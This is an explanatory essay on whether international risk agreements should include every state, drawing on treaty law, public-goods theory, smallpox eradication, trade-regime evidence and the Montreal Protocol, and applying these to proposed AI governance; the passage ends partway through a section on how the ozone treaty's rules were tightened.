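# Leaving no state out of international agreements on shared risks, from the ozone treaty to AI

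## What it means to leave no state out, and why a risk regime might need to

An international regime has universal participation when every state may join it and nearly all have. A regime here means the rules, bodies and habits that states use to manage one problem together. Governments have built regimes against dangers that cross borders, including damage to the ozone layer, climate change, the spread of nuclear weapons, money laundering and epidemics. More recently, they have discussed one for artificial intelligence (AI).

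Many people argue that an agreement against such a danger works only if every state can take part, regardless of wealth or location. The usual objection is that greater breadth, meaning the inclusion of more states, may make an agreement slower and less strict. Strictness here means how much an agreement changes what its members would have done without it. Both claims are hard to assess while "inclusive" has several meanings, since a regime can be open in one respect and closed in another.

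### Who joins, who writes and who must comply

Membership is the most visible kind of openness. Treaties generally state in their closing clauses which states may become parties, and these rules differ widely. A United Nations summary of treaty practice cites the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, which is open to all states and to certain self-governing territories and international organisations. It also cites the International Natural Rubber Agreement of 1987, which was open only to governments invited to the UN's conference on rubber.

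Even if every state is invited to join a treaty, those that join after the negotiations have ended accept a text that others settled. A treaty legally binds only the states that consent to it, but outsiders may follow the same rules in practice. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Many states that are not full members adopt its standards because they see this as in their own interest, even though they had little or no part in writing them.

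A state may be missing from a regime because it cannot join or because it chooses not to. Only a state that chooses not to join is a "holdout." Changing the membership rule helps a state that the rule shuts out, but a holdout needs better terms or a stronger incentive.

States can be excluded from agreements because of their geography, wealth or capability. The Council of Europe, a regional organisation, explains in its treaty glossary that a state that took no part in negotiating a treaty may need an invitation from the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's governing body, before it can join. The state can request an invitation, but the committee decides whether to issue one. A grouping that chooses its members by wealth, region, capability or political alignment is a club, and much of the early diplomacy on AI took place in clubs. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026),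 a legal scholar's review essay on the global governance of AI, lists several selective groups with founding documents on AI, including the G7 group of rich industrial democracies, the G20 group of large economies and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It also cites a UN estimate that a hundred states belonged to none of the seven main initiatives.

Cost can exclude a state even when the rules allow it to take part. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) describes a measles programme that American agencies planned in the 1960s for a group of West African countries, which would have to pay for the vaccine themselves after four years. The vaccine cost $1.75 a dose, and these countries could not afford even yellow fever vaccine at 10 cents a dose.

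### From signature to entry into force

The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* sets out the steps by which a text becomes law. Adoption fixes the wording. Where a treaty also requires ratification, signature shows that a state is willing to continue the process. Signing does not yet bind the state to the treaty's terms, but the state must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies, and the interval between signature and ratification gives its government time to obtain approval at home and pass any laws it needs. A state that did not sign can usually accede instead, with the same effect, if the treaty allows it. A state may also attach a reservation, declaring that certain provisions will not apply to it, unless the treaty forbids this.

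A treaty enters into force when it becomes binding, and it binds only the states that have consented to it. Most multilateral treaties enter into force after a set number of ratifications. Some instead require acceptance by states that account for a set share of the relevant activity. The United Nations handbook on treaty clauses cites the terms of an international copper body, which took effect once states with at least 80 per cent of the copper trade had accepted them, and those of a jute body, which required 60 per cent. Under such a clause, a few large traders can bring an agreement into force while most states are still outside it, and a large trader that stays out can delay it.

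Negotiators also need a rule for making decisions. Under consensus, a decision passes only if no participating state formally objects. The UN's *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for student simulations, describes consensus as adoption without a vote, so if 192 members accept a text and one asks for a vote, there is no consensus. Consensus differs from unanimity because a state may dislike parts of a text and still let it pass. The General Assembly adopts roughly 80 per cent of its resolutions by consensus.

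The consensus rule lets each participant block a decision. In March 2013 a UN conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, had to decide by consensus, and Syria, Iran and North Korea objected. According to DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*, the General Assembly adopted the treaty a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Supporters got the treaty adopted by moving it to a body that could vote, but it started without the three objectors.

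### The case for a global regime

Chesterman mentions equity and AI's varied effects on different communities as reasons to involve more states in governing the technology. Perhaps the strongest argument, he writes, is that "for any regime to be effective it will need to be global". He compares AI with climate change and pandemic preparedness, where many states must act together, and with terrorism and cybersecurity, where a bad actor can shift or mask its location. He offers these as analogies and does not test the claim. The two pairs also involve different mechanisms.

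One mechanism is displacement, in which a restricted activity moves to a state that doesn't restrict it. Suppose a government requires expensive safety tests before a company may release an AI model. If moving its work abroad costs less than the tests, the company moves, and the government loses the business but is still exposed to the danger, which crosses borders. Other governments that foresee this have less reason to legislate. Chesterman expects companies to look for permissive jurisdictions in this way. There is better evidence from conservation, where recent work cited in *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* suggests that broad international collaboration generally reduced the environmental harm that forest protection pushes elsewhere.

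An activity can move only to a state that is able to host it, however, and not every state is. Training the most capable AI models takes enormous computing power, and Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that a small number of countries held most of the cloud-computing industry and the semiconductor supply chain it depends on. As long as that remains true, an agreement among those countries would leave a company few other places to train such models.

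The weakest-link problem is harsher, because the least careful state sets the level of safety for all and the others cannot make up for it. In *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, published in a magazine of the International Monetary Fund, the political scientist Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Suleyman (2023) apply this reasoning to AI. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a model that escapes in one country can soon be everywhere. They conclude that a single defection from a regime could let a dangerous model out, and that joining should therefore be easy and leaving hard. Their conclusion assumes that one future malign model could do very great damage by itself. They argue from the economics of copying and give no example of such damage. When they call for inclusive governance, they chiefly mean that AI companies should be parties to international agreements.

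The argument from legitimacy is that states may comply more readily with rules they helped make. The UN's guide gives this as the reason for preferring consensus. The guide's reasoning is that General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, and a state that did not vote for one is less likely to carry it out. Ho and colleagues raise a related worry that a small club of like-minded countries can decide more easily but may find it harder to enlist others afterwards. Neither source measures the effect. If the argument is right, states need to take part in the drafting, because an open invitation to sign a finished text would do little to make them more likely to comply.

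### How separate efforts combine

How much damage one absent state does depends on how states' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied this in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) for public goods, which are benefits that everyone enjoys and nobody can be denied. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of the individual contributions. Hirshleifer added two other rules. Under the best-shot rule, the amount is the largest single contribution, and under the weakest-link rule, it is the smallest.

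In this example, three states can each contribute up to 10 units of effort, and they contribute 10, 10 and 0. The table gives the result under each rule, then shows what happens if the third state does contribute something.

| Rule | Result of 10, 10 and 0 | Third state gives 4 | Third state gives 10 (the maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts add up | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| Only the best counts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
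| Only the worst counts | 0 | 4 | 10 |

If two of three equal states take part and their efforts add up, the group already has two thirds of what it could achieve. Bringing in another state then helps in proportion to what that state can contribute, so large states matter a great deal and very small ones hardly at all. The third state's participation changes nothing if the outcome depends only on the best effort. If the outcome depends only on the worst effort, the third state's absence undoes everything the other two have done.

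*Why cooperate?*, a book by the economist Scott Barrett, applies these patterns to states. It discusses aggregate efforts, single best efforts and weakest links, and notes that one state or a few can supply a single-best-effort good alone. Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the announcement of a talk Barrett gave on the subject, mentions a problem of each sort. Climate change is an aggregate-effort problem because it depends on total emissions. Deflecting an asteroid is a single-best-effort problem because one capable state could do it for everyone. Polio is a weakest-link problem because it can return to any country for as long as it circulates in another.

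The incentive to free-ride, or benefit from others' restraint without contributing, also depends on how efforts combine. Where efforts add up, a state that withholds one unit of effort saves that whole unit but loses only its own share of a benefit spread over everyone, so it is tempted to withhold. Where only the best effort counts, each state is tempted to wait for another to act, because a second effort no larger than the first adds nothing. Where only the worst effort counts, a state that does less than the others lowers the result for itself as well, so it cannot free-ride on their work. Hirshleifer accordingly found that undersupply is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than under simple addition, and worse under the best-shot rule.

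A state therefore has the least reason to be absent in the pattern where a single absence does the most harm, provided that it wants the result and can afford its share. Some states may not want the result, or may be unable to afford their share.

### Smallpox eradication

Smallpox is the only human disease the world has eradicated, and the campaign against it was a nearly pure weakest-link problem. *Challenges to global measles eradication* distinguishes elimination, which clears a disease from one area, from eradication, which reduces it to zero so that fresh transmission is impossible. A country that had eliminated smallpox still had to guard against infection from abroad. Cohen (2019), in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a review of 118 publications on the campaign, cites the phrase "ping-pong smallpox" for how countries could keep reinfecting one another.

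The Soviet Union proposed a global campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1958, and the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) approved it the following year, but little happened. A WHO conference in 1960 concluded that states could not eradicate the disease territory by territory, and urged all countries in the affected regions to run their vaccination campaigns at the same time. Some did, but Brazil, which had the largest burden of smallpox in the Americas, and many African countries declined to begin. Cohen reports that their absence put success in whole regions in doubt.

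Money did more to change this than appeals did. In 1966 the WHO's director-general put a ten-year plan to the assembly, with a budget of $2.4 million a year. The assembly usually agrees by acclamation, but it debated this plan for three days and then passed it with 60 votes, two more than it needed. Cohen judges that the dedicated funds available from 1967 were critical in persuading countries to expand their programmes, even where the sums were small. Smallpox was endemic in 31 countries in 1967 and in five in 1973: India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal and Ethiopia.

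Much of the work went into raising the lowest standard. Henderson, the American physician who directed the campaign, recalled that perhaps 80 per cent or more of the vaccines intended for it in 1967 were seriously substandard. Laboratories in developing countries received a production manual, expert advice and freeze-drying machines, and by 1973 all the vaccine met the requirements. India sent 130,000 health workers to search for cases, village by village and eventually house by house. The last natural case appeared on 26 October 1977 in Merka, Somalia, which was not on the 1973 list. Henderson said officials there had refused to report cases until they became epidemics. The WHO declared smallpox eradicated on 8 May 1980 (*Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*).

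Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* puts the cost of smallpox eradication at $98 million for international donors and $200 million for the countries where the disease was endemic. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, calculated that the benefits to the world exceeded the costs by more than 400 to 1. By his account the project very nearly failed, even though theory suggested that free-riding should not have threatened it. Some countries could not eliminate the disease without help from others, and that help was hard to raise. In a weakest-link problem, then, a rich state may have to pay for a poor state's share to protect itself.

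The smallpox campaign gives weaker support to the view that all states must agree before any of them starts, or that all must follow the same rules. It began after a vote that passed by a margin of two, and Cohen describes it as a collection of national programmes that each worked differently. It also had advantages that efforts against other dangers lack. Smallpox has no animal host, a single dose of vaccine gave lasting protection, and no government gained anything from having the disease on its territory.

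A government may gain a good deal from AI activity that alarms its neighbours, so one of the two conditions for a willing weakest link is in doubt. AI also fits more than one pattern. Finding a reliable way to make models safe is a best-shot problem, because if researchers in one country find one and publish it, every other country can use it. The escape of a dangerous model, as Bremmer and Suleyman describe it, is a weakest-link problem, but only among states where somebody could build or hold one. That group is likely to grow. Ho and colleagues cite estimates from before 2023 that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost $1 million four years later. An agreement that needs only a handful of states at signing may need many more within a decade.

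### Obstacles to including every state

Free-riding and cost are obstacles in any regime, and regimes usually respond by assisting states that cannot afford to comply and penalizing those that refuse. Ho and colleagues suggest that participants in an AI regime could reserve access to advanced models or computing for one another, or refuse imports of AI from uncertified countries, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries that the International Civil Aviation Organization has not certified.

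Distrust is harder to resolve with money. A state may stay out of a high-stakes agreement because it fears that others will cheat in secret. Inspections would reassure it, but they raise concerns about sovereignty and could expose state secrets to an adversary. Ho and colleagues point out that negotiations over verification were difficult for the chemical weapons treaty and failed for the biological weapons treaty. Rivalry makes these problems worse. According to Bremmer and Suleyman, the United States and China each want to achieve supremacy in AI and deny it to the other, which gives both a reason to put speed ahead of restraint.

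Finally, governments may disagree about what counts as a state. During the Cold War, a permanent member of the UN Security Council could keep a country out of the UN for political reasons. Permanent members had no such veto in the UN's specialised agencies, such as the WHO, and some of the excluded countries joined those. Treaty drafters therefore used the "Vienna formula", which opens a treaty to members of the UN, its specialised agencies or the International Atomic Energy Agency, to parties to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, and to any other state that the General Assembly invites. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons instead named the British, Soviet and American governments as joint keepers of the treaty, so that a government that one of them did not recognise could deliver its ratification to another. The Vienna formula admits most disputed cases,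 though in practice it does not help Taiwan, which has its own government but no seat at the UN.

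## Whether more members make an agreement weaker or slower

Many scholars of international relations see a trade-off between an agreement's breadth and its strictness. Reluctant states might weaken the text during negotiations, or refuse to join if it is already strict. A large group might also take longer to agree.

### How the least willing state sets the terms

In a 1980 book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic, the political scientist Arild Underdal argued that where states can act together only if all the significant parties agree, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". He called this the law of the least ambitious program. Hovi and Sprinz (2006) explain in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that the law assumes that a decision needs the consent of every state it covers, and that each state rationally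 pursues its own gains without regard to those of other states.

Under the consensus rule, a new participant can lower the limit on what states agree to but cannot raise it. Suppose five states negotiate a common cut in pollution, and the largest cuts they would accept are 50, 40, 40, 30 and 20 per cent. They can agree on 20 per cent at most. If a sixth state joins that would accept only 5 per cent, the limit falls to 5. If the sixth state would accept 60 per cent, the limit stays at 20.

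Gould (2016) found that over 40 per cent of a sample of international organisations used consensus in 2012, and that the share had risen abruptly since 1990. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of environmental regimes in which unanimity or consensus made up 47 per cent of the formal decision rules but 79 per cent of the rules states followed in practice. Governments apparently often seek consensus even where the treaty lets them vote.

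Underdal later narrowed his claim to states that an agreement cannot do without. Other states can go ahead without a reluctant government if they don't need it, as they did when the Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force without the United States. They can also change its mind. In the 1980s, a European directive on pollution from large combustion plants needed unanimous approval, and Britain was the least willing to accept it. The other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain was the only opponent left, and it gave way. When European talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled, a change from unanimity to majority voting made an ambitious standard possible.

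The consensus rule makes strict rules hard to adopt, but it can also protect them once they are adopted. Underdal's law assumes that states go back to acting alone if they fail to agree, but in an established regime the existing rules usually stay in force. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the UN sanctions on Iraq in 1990. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions at the start, but once they were in place, any permanent member could veto their removal.

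### Why states stay out of a strict agreement

Underdal's law concerns states that take part in the bargaining. In the 1990s Barrett, the economist who analysed the smallpox campaign, modelled why states stay out of environmental treaties. He looked for a stable membership, one that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

A simple version has 20 identical states that can each supply one unit of restraint. A state that supplies its unit loses 10, and every state, including that one, gains 3. A state acting alone would lose 10 to gain 3, so it does nothing. If all 20 acted, each would gain 60 and lose 10, for a net gain of 50. The members of a treaty decide together whether to act, and outsiders do nothing.

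A treaty among three states fails, because each would receive 9 and pay 10. With four members, each receives 12 and pays 10, for a net gain of 2. None of the four leaves, because the other three would then stop and the state that left would get nothing. No fifth state joins, because it receives 12 for free as an outsider, but as a member it would receive 15 and pay 10, a net gain of only 5. Any larger group breaks up because a state that leaves can count on the rest to continue.

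Four states therefore join, and the other 16 free-ride on them. The table compares this treaty with one that requires only a quarter of a unit from each of the 20 states, and with full restraint by all of them.

| | 4 members, one unit each | 20 members, a quarter unit each | 20 members, one unit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total restraint | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Net gain of each member | 2 | 12.5 | 50 |
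| Net gain of each outsider | 12 | (no outsiders) | (no outsiders) |
| Effect on a member of leaving | Loses 2 | Gains 1.75 | Gains 7 |

The weak treaty with 20 members produces more restraint than the strict treaty with four, and every state does better under it, even the 16 that were free-riding. But the weak treaty is not stable by itself, because a state that leaves saves 2.5 in costs and loses only 0.75 in benefits. The other 19 could threaten to abandon the treaty if one left, but the threat would not be believable, because each would still gain 11.75 by keeping the treaty going.

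A state would have to lose more than 1.75 in some other way by leaving, such as through reduced aid or trade. The ozone treaty imposed a penalty of this kind by limiting trade with non-parties, and the economist William Nordhaus has proposed a climate club that would put tariffs on outsiders. In this model, a penalty worth 2 would keep all 20 states in an agreement that requires a quarter of a unit of restraint from each, but not in one that requires a whole unit, because a state would then gain 7 by leaving. The trade-off between membership and restraint therefore depends on how heavily members can penalize a state for leaving. A penalty above 7 would allow both full membership and full restraint.

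### Starting small or starting with everyone

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that a treaty that begins with a few committed states and admits others later tends to become stricter than one that begins with many members. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with 11 states, numbered from the most willing to cut pollution to the least. The members vote on one limit for everybody, and the limit that the middle member prefers wins. If all 11 join, the middle member is state 6, but if only the first five join, it is state 3, which prefers a stricter limit. The five can then admit other states as they become willing to accept that limit.

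A stricter limit does not necessarily mean less pollution, however. Suppose that without a treaty state 1 would emit 1 tonne, state 2 would emit 2, and so on up to 11, for a total of 66. A limit of 3 tonnes among the first five states cuts the total only to 63. A limit of 6 tonnes for all 11 cuts it to 51, if the states that lose the vote abide by it. Starting with fewer states and a stricter limit cuts pollution more only if the others join later. If the limit of 3 eventually applied to all 11, the total would be 30.

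Gilligan showed that the trade-off disappears if members can have different limits. If two of the three states around a lake are committed to cleaning it up and the third is reluctant, the two can accept strict limits while the third accepts a looser one that still requires it to cut pollution. The two have no reason to relax their own limits to attract the third, because it prefers its neighbours to pollute less.

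Gilligan's proof uses a bargaining model. Each state has a preferred level for its own pollution and wants everyone else's to be zero. One state proposes which states should take part and what each may emit, and every invited state must accept before the treaty takes effect. He proved that adding a member never loosens the existing members' limits, except possibly that of the state making the proposal. In his numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2.

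| | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, which makes the proposal | 1 | 0.465 | 0.514 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.333 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 6 | 3.465 | 2.182 |

When the heaviest polluter is included, three of the other states cut more. They gain so much from its cuts that state 1 can demand deeper cuts from them and still get their agreement. State 1 uses part of that advantage to pollute slightly more itself.

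The proof does not solve Barrett's problem. State 5 would be better off outside the treaty while the other four cut their pollution, and it signs only because a refusal would leave all five without a treaty. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, since real treaties seldom need every relevant state to take effect. He shows that a reluctant state need not weaken everyone else's duties once it joins the negotiations, but the others still have to persuade it to join.

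Some agreements cannot give members different duties. States that share a currency have one money supply, for example, and Gilligan notes that Europe's monetary union prompted a debate about letting a core of committed states go first. Weakest-link problems, such as the escape of a dangerous AI model, raise the same difficulty because a looser rule for one country would reduce everyone's protection. The trade-off between wide membership and strong rules may therefore be hardest to avoid in the problems where an absent state does the most damage.

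### Evidence from environmental treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had pointed to a plan for protecting the Mediterranean that won consensus by dropping any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution then increased. One failure cannot establish a general pattern. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) looked for a pattern across 211 environmental treaties and protocols that they classed as open to all countries. They recorded which design features each text contained and counted how many states had ratified it by 2006. They used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely, and allowed for how long each treaty had been open.

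A negative coefficient in the table means that treaties with the feature had fewer ratifications than otherwise similar treaties without it. For example, the coefficient of −0.356 for specific obligations corresponds to 30 per cent fewer ratifications.

| Design feature | Coefficient | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|---|
| Specific obligations, such as numerical targets | −0.356 | 30% fewer |
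| A new secretariat for the treaty | −0.421 | 34% fewer |
| Use of an existing secretariat | −0.172 | No clear effect |
| Monitoring | 0.056 | No clear effect |
| Enforcement | 0.058 | No clear effect |
| Dispute settlement | 0.254 | 29% more |
| Assistance for any member | 0.583 | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 2.012 | 648% more |

Treaties with precise targets tended to have fewer members, as the supposed trade-off implies, but those with monitoring and enforcement did not. Bernauer and colleagues had expected secretariats to attract members. To explain why new secretariats did not, they suggest that the treaties with them may be more demanding. Treaties on global public goods had 45 per cent fewer ratifications than those on national public goods, which fits the theory of free-riding.

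The large figure for aid to developing countries probably partly reflects the kind of treaty involved, because negotiators are more likely to offer aid when they need many poor countries to join. One of the study's examples is a European convention on transporting animals, whose negotiators had little reason to offer such aid or to attract distant members. Even so, the association with aid was stronger among the poorest countries than in the whole sample, as one would expect if aid does help them to join.

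Bernauer and colleagues also could not tell strong monitoring from weak, because they recorded only whether a treaty had any. States may have ignored provisions they knew were nominal when deciding whether to join. Negotiators may also have removed the most demanding terms before the treaties opened for ratification, and the hardest problems may never have produced a treaty. The study therefore gives fairly good reason to doubt that monitoring clauses deter states from joining a finished treaty, but much weaker reason to doubt that large groups write weaker treaties.

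### Two weapons treaties

Of the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, the one with substantial monitoring has more members. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened in 1993, set up an organisation that inspects military sites and chemical plants and has verified the destruction of its members' declared stockpiles. The chemical convention has 193 members, while the biological convention, which opened two decades earlier, has more than 185.

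Inspections have therefore not kept the chemical convention small, though they may have deterred a few governments, since North Korea joined the biological convention but has stayed out of the chemical one. The lack of inspections has also done harm, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the biological convention. Inspections do not guarantee compliance, however. Investigators from the chemical weapons organisation have blamed Syria for chemical attacks carried out after it joined in 2013.

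From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a verification protocol under which states would declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose defence work and commercial secrets. The negotiations collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

Counting ratifications would miss this failure, because the convention kept its members but never became stricter. Bernauer and colleagues could not rule out this kind of loss of strictness during bargaining. Broad membership was not obviously the cause, because the state that ended the talks was the most powerful one taking part, and any smaller group with a serious claim to control biological weapons would have wanted it as a member. Biological weapons were also harder to control than chemical weapons, since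 a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample with ordinary equipment.

### What happened as the trade regime grew

An agreement might also weaken after it enters into force, as new members join. In the conference paper *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) examined this in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995. They measured strictness by how much more two countries traded when both were members. Their main analysis used 681,086 yearly observations of imports between pairs of countries from 1948 to 2012.

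GATT membership raised imports between members by about 20 per cent at the start, when ten had formally joined. This was its largest effect, and it was no longer statistically detectable once there were about 60 members, around 1964. The WTO began with a larger effect, about 48 per cent among 98 members, but this too had become undetectable by about 2005, when there were roughly 148. A more demanding method showed the same decline for the WTO but no effect of the GATT at any size. With looser controls, the GATT's effect shrank but never disappeared.

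Bearce and colleagues blame the consensus rule. Any member could block new rules, so governments that had lowered their tariffs could protect their industries in ways the existing rules did not cover. Under the GATT, a state that lost a dispute could also block the ruling against it. The WTO let a ruling stand unless every member agreed to reject it. But appointments to its appeals body still needed consensus, and the United States blocked them until, by December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case.

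This explanation is plausible, but the statistics do not separate it from others. Membership grew in almost every year, so anything else that gradually reduced the advantage of belonging would produce much the same pattern. The estimates account for changes that affected a single country's trade as a whole, but not for every change in how members treated one another. Even if the effect on each pair of members is weaker, total trade can still be higher, because ten members form 45 pairs and 30 members form 435. The WTO began with nearly 100 members, yet its rules were stricter than those of the GATT. Members were able to agree on them largely because the United States and the European Community used their power to close the negotiations.

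### Whether larger groups take longer

The statistical evidence on membership and negotiating time is thin, and most of it comes from trade. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose (2012) studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took an average of 28 months to negotiate. They estimated that doubling the number of partners lowers the rate at which ongoing talks end in a deal by about 36 per cent (a coefficient of −0.642 on the logarithm of the number of partners). The rate was also about half as high when the partners came from different regions, so a varied membership may also slow talks.

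Moser and Rose also list the GATT's negotiating rounds. The 1947 round had 23 participants and took six months, while the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, had 123 and took 91 months. Between these two, rounds with more participants did not always take longer. One with 38 participants took seven months in 1950 and 1951, but one with 26 took 22 months a decade later. The subject matter also changed, as the Uruguay Round added services and intellectual property to trade in goods. The WTO's next round, which began in 2001 and came to include 153 participants, effectively ended after 14 years without a full agreement.

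*On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* found that trade agreements with more far-reaching provisions took significantly longer to negotiate and ratify. A small group that writes a strict treaty may therefore lose some of the time it saved by being small.

Other choices also affect how long negotiations take. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 agreements and found that the length of negotiations depended partly on whether a body other than a state made the first proposal. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that negotiations took twice as long for agreements without an expiry date as for time-limited or otherwise short-term ones. A government that expects to be bound indefinitely has more reason to hold out for better terms. Negotiators who want every state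 to join quickly could therefore try a fixed term before inviting fewer states, although members would have to agree again to renew the treaty when it expired.

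## How the ozone treaty became both strict and universal

Every UN member is a party to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the treaty has ended almost all use of the chemicals it set out to control. It is evidence that an agreement can be both broad and strict. The protocol began with few signatories and modest limits. Twenty-four states and the European Community signed it on the first day, and it required them only to halve their use of five gases and freeze their use of three others.

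The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation from the sun that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used at the time in aerosol sprays, refrigerators and foams, would destroy ozone. These gases last for decades and spread around the world, so the damage depends on total emissions, and states are tempted to leave the cuts to others.

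### From the Vienna Convention to universal ratification

The Vienna Convention of March 1985, which 28 states and organisations signed, committed its parties to cooperate on research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs because governments could not agree on them. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in aerosols, a use the United States had already mostly banned in 1978. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its producers little because they had capacity to spare. Two months after the convention, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole".

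Formal talks on a protocol with binding limits opened in December 1986 and took nine months. Around 60 governments attended the final conference in Montreal, but the main bargain was between the United States and the European Community, whose companies dominated production. China and India did not sign.

Article 16 of the protocol provided that the treaty would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states or regional organisations had ratified it and together represented two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. The second condition prevented a group of minor users from bringing the treaty into force by themselves. It also assured each large user that the treaty would not bind it while most of its competitors remained free. By the deadline, 29 states and the European Community had ratified, together representing about 82 per cent of world consumption.

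Universal membership took another two decades. In September 2009, Timor-Leste became the last UN member to ratify the protocol, which now has 198 parties, including the European Union and a few states outside the UN. The protocol took effect quickly because it did not wait for every state to join, though any state could do so from the beginning.

### The trade ban and the grace period

If a few rich countries cut production, companies could make CFCs elsewhere and sell them to states outside the treaty, or sell refrigerators containing them back to the parties. Article 4 therefore requires each party to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties. Parties also agreed to restrict imports of products containing these substances.

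The protocol's original text also limited exports to non-parties through the way it counted consumption. It defined a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 would normally count 80 tonnes against its limit. But from 1993, exports to non-parties were no longer subtracted. If the 20 tonnes went to a non-party, the exporter had to count all 100, so it could keep selling to non-parties only by using less at home.

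These rules penalized states for staying out, as Barrett's model requires, and the penalty grew as more states joined. A non-party in 1989 could still trade freely with other non-parties, but non-parties accounted for less than a fifth of world consumption, and each new ratification reduced that share. The ban was also a more believable threat than a trade penalty that hurts the states imposing it. It protected the parties' own chemical companies from outside competition, so governments had little reason to waive it.

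The ban depended on a state's conduct as well as its legal status. Article 4 as first adopted let parties accept imports from a non-party if they judged that it fully complied with the controls and it had submitted data to show this. A government that had reasons not to ratify could therefore avoid the penalty by following the rules.

Countries that had barely begun to use CFCs would have had little reason to join a treaty that offered only penalties, so Article 5 gave them more time. A developing country could delay its compliance by ten years to meet its basic domestic needs, provided its annual use of the controlled substances stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person. The United States used more than 1 kilogram per person at the time.

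This concession could have undone the treaty. China and India had about 2 billion people between them in 1990. If both had joined and used their full allowance, they would have consumed about 600,000 tonnes a year, more than half of the world's CFC consumption in 1986, though outside the treaty they would have had no limit. The delay made joining easier, but it didn't help developing countries switch away from CFCs once the ten years were over.

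### China, India and the Multilateral Fund

The Chinese and Indian governments planned to supply refrigerators to very large numbers of households. They objected that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and that their companies would own the patents on the substitutes. At talks in 1989 and 1990, China and India said they would join only if they received money for the extra costs and access to the new technology. Many other developing countries were also waiting for firm promises of assistance before they ratified.

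The parties met most of these demands in London in June 1990 by creating the Multilateral Fund. Rich parties pay into the fund, which covers the agreed incremental costs of compliance, the extra amount a developing country spends because of the treaty. If a factory would have spent $1 million on new equipment anyway and a CFC-free version costs $1.3 million, the fund can cover the $300,000 difference. The United States had opposed a new fund until shortly before the meeting, and it insisted that the fund set no precedent for other environmental problems.

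In the first budget, for 1991 to 1993, donors promised $160 million, plus another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

The two governments did not get everything they wanted on technology. India had sought a firm obligation to transfer it, but the amended protocol requires parties only to take "every practicable step" to do so on fair and most favourable terms, and companies kept their patents. The parties did acknowledge in the amendment that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on whether the money and technology arrived.

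Developing countries also gained a share of control over the fund. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. China and India had played little part in writing the 1987 treaty, but they negotiated the terms on which they joined.

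The effects of the fund and the trade ban are hard to separate because both applied to most of the states that joined after 1990. The order of events suggests that money mattered, since the ban was already in the treaty when China and India were refusing to join. Bernauer and colleagues also found a strong association between aid for developing countries and ratification. The ban probably did more to persuade countries that exported electronics or appliances to the parties.

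### How the parties tightened the rules

The parties can change the protocol in two ways. An amendment, which they need to add a new class of chemicals, binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment changes the limits or deadlines for substances the protocol already controls, and it binds every party without new ratification, normally six months after the UN notifies them. A government can opt out of an adjustment only by leaving the treaty.

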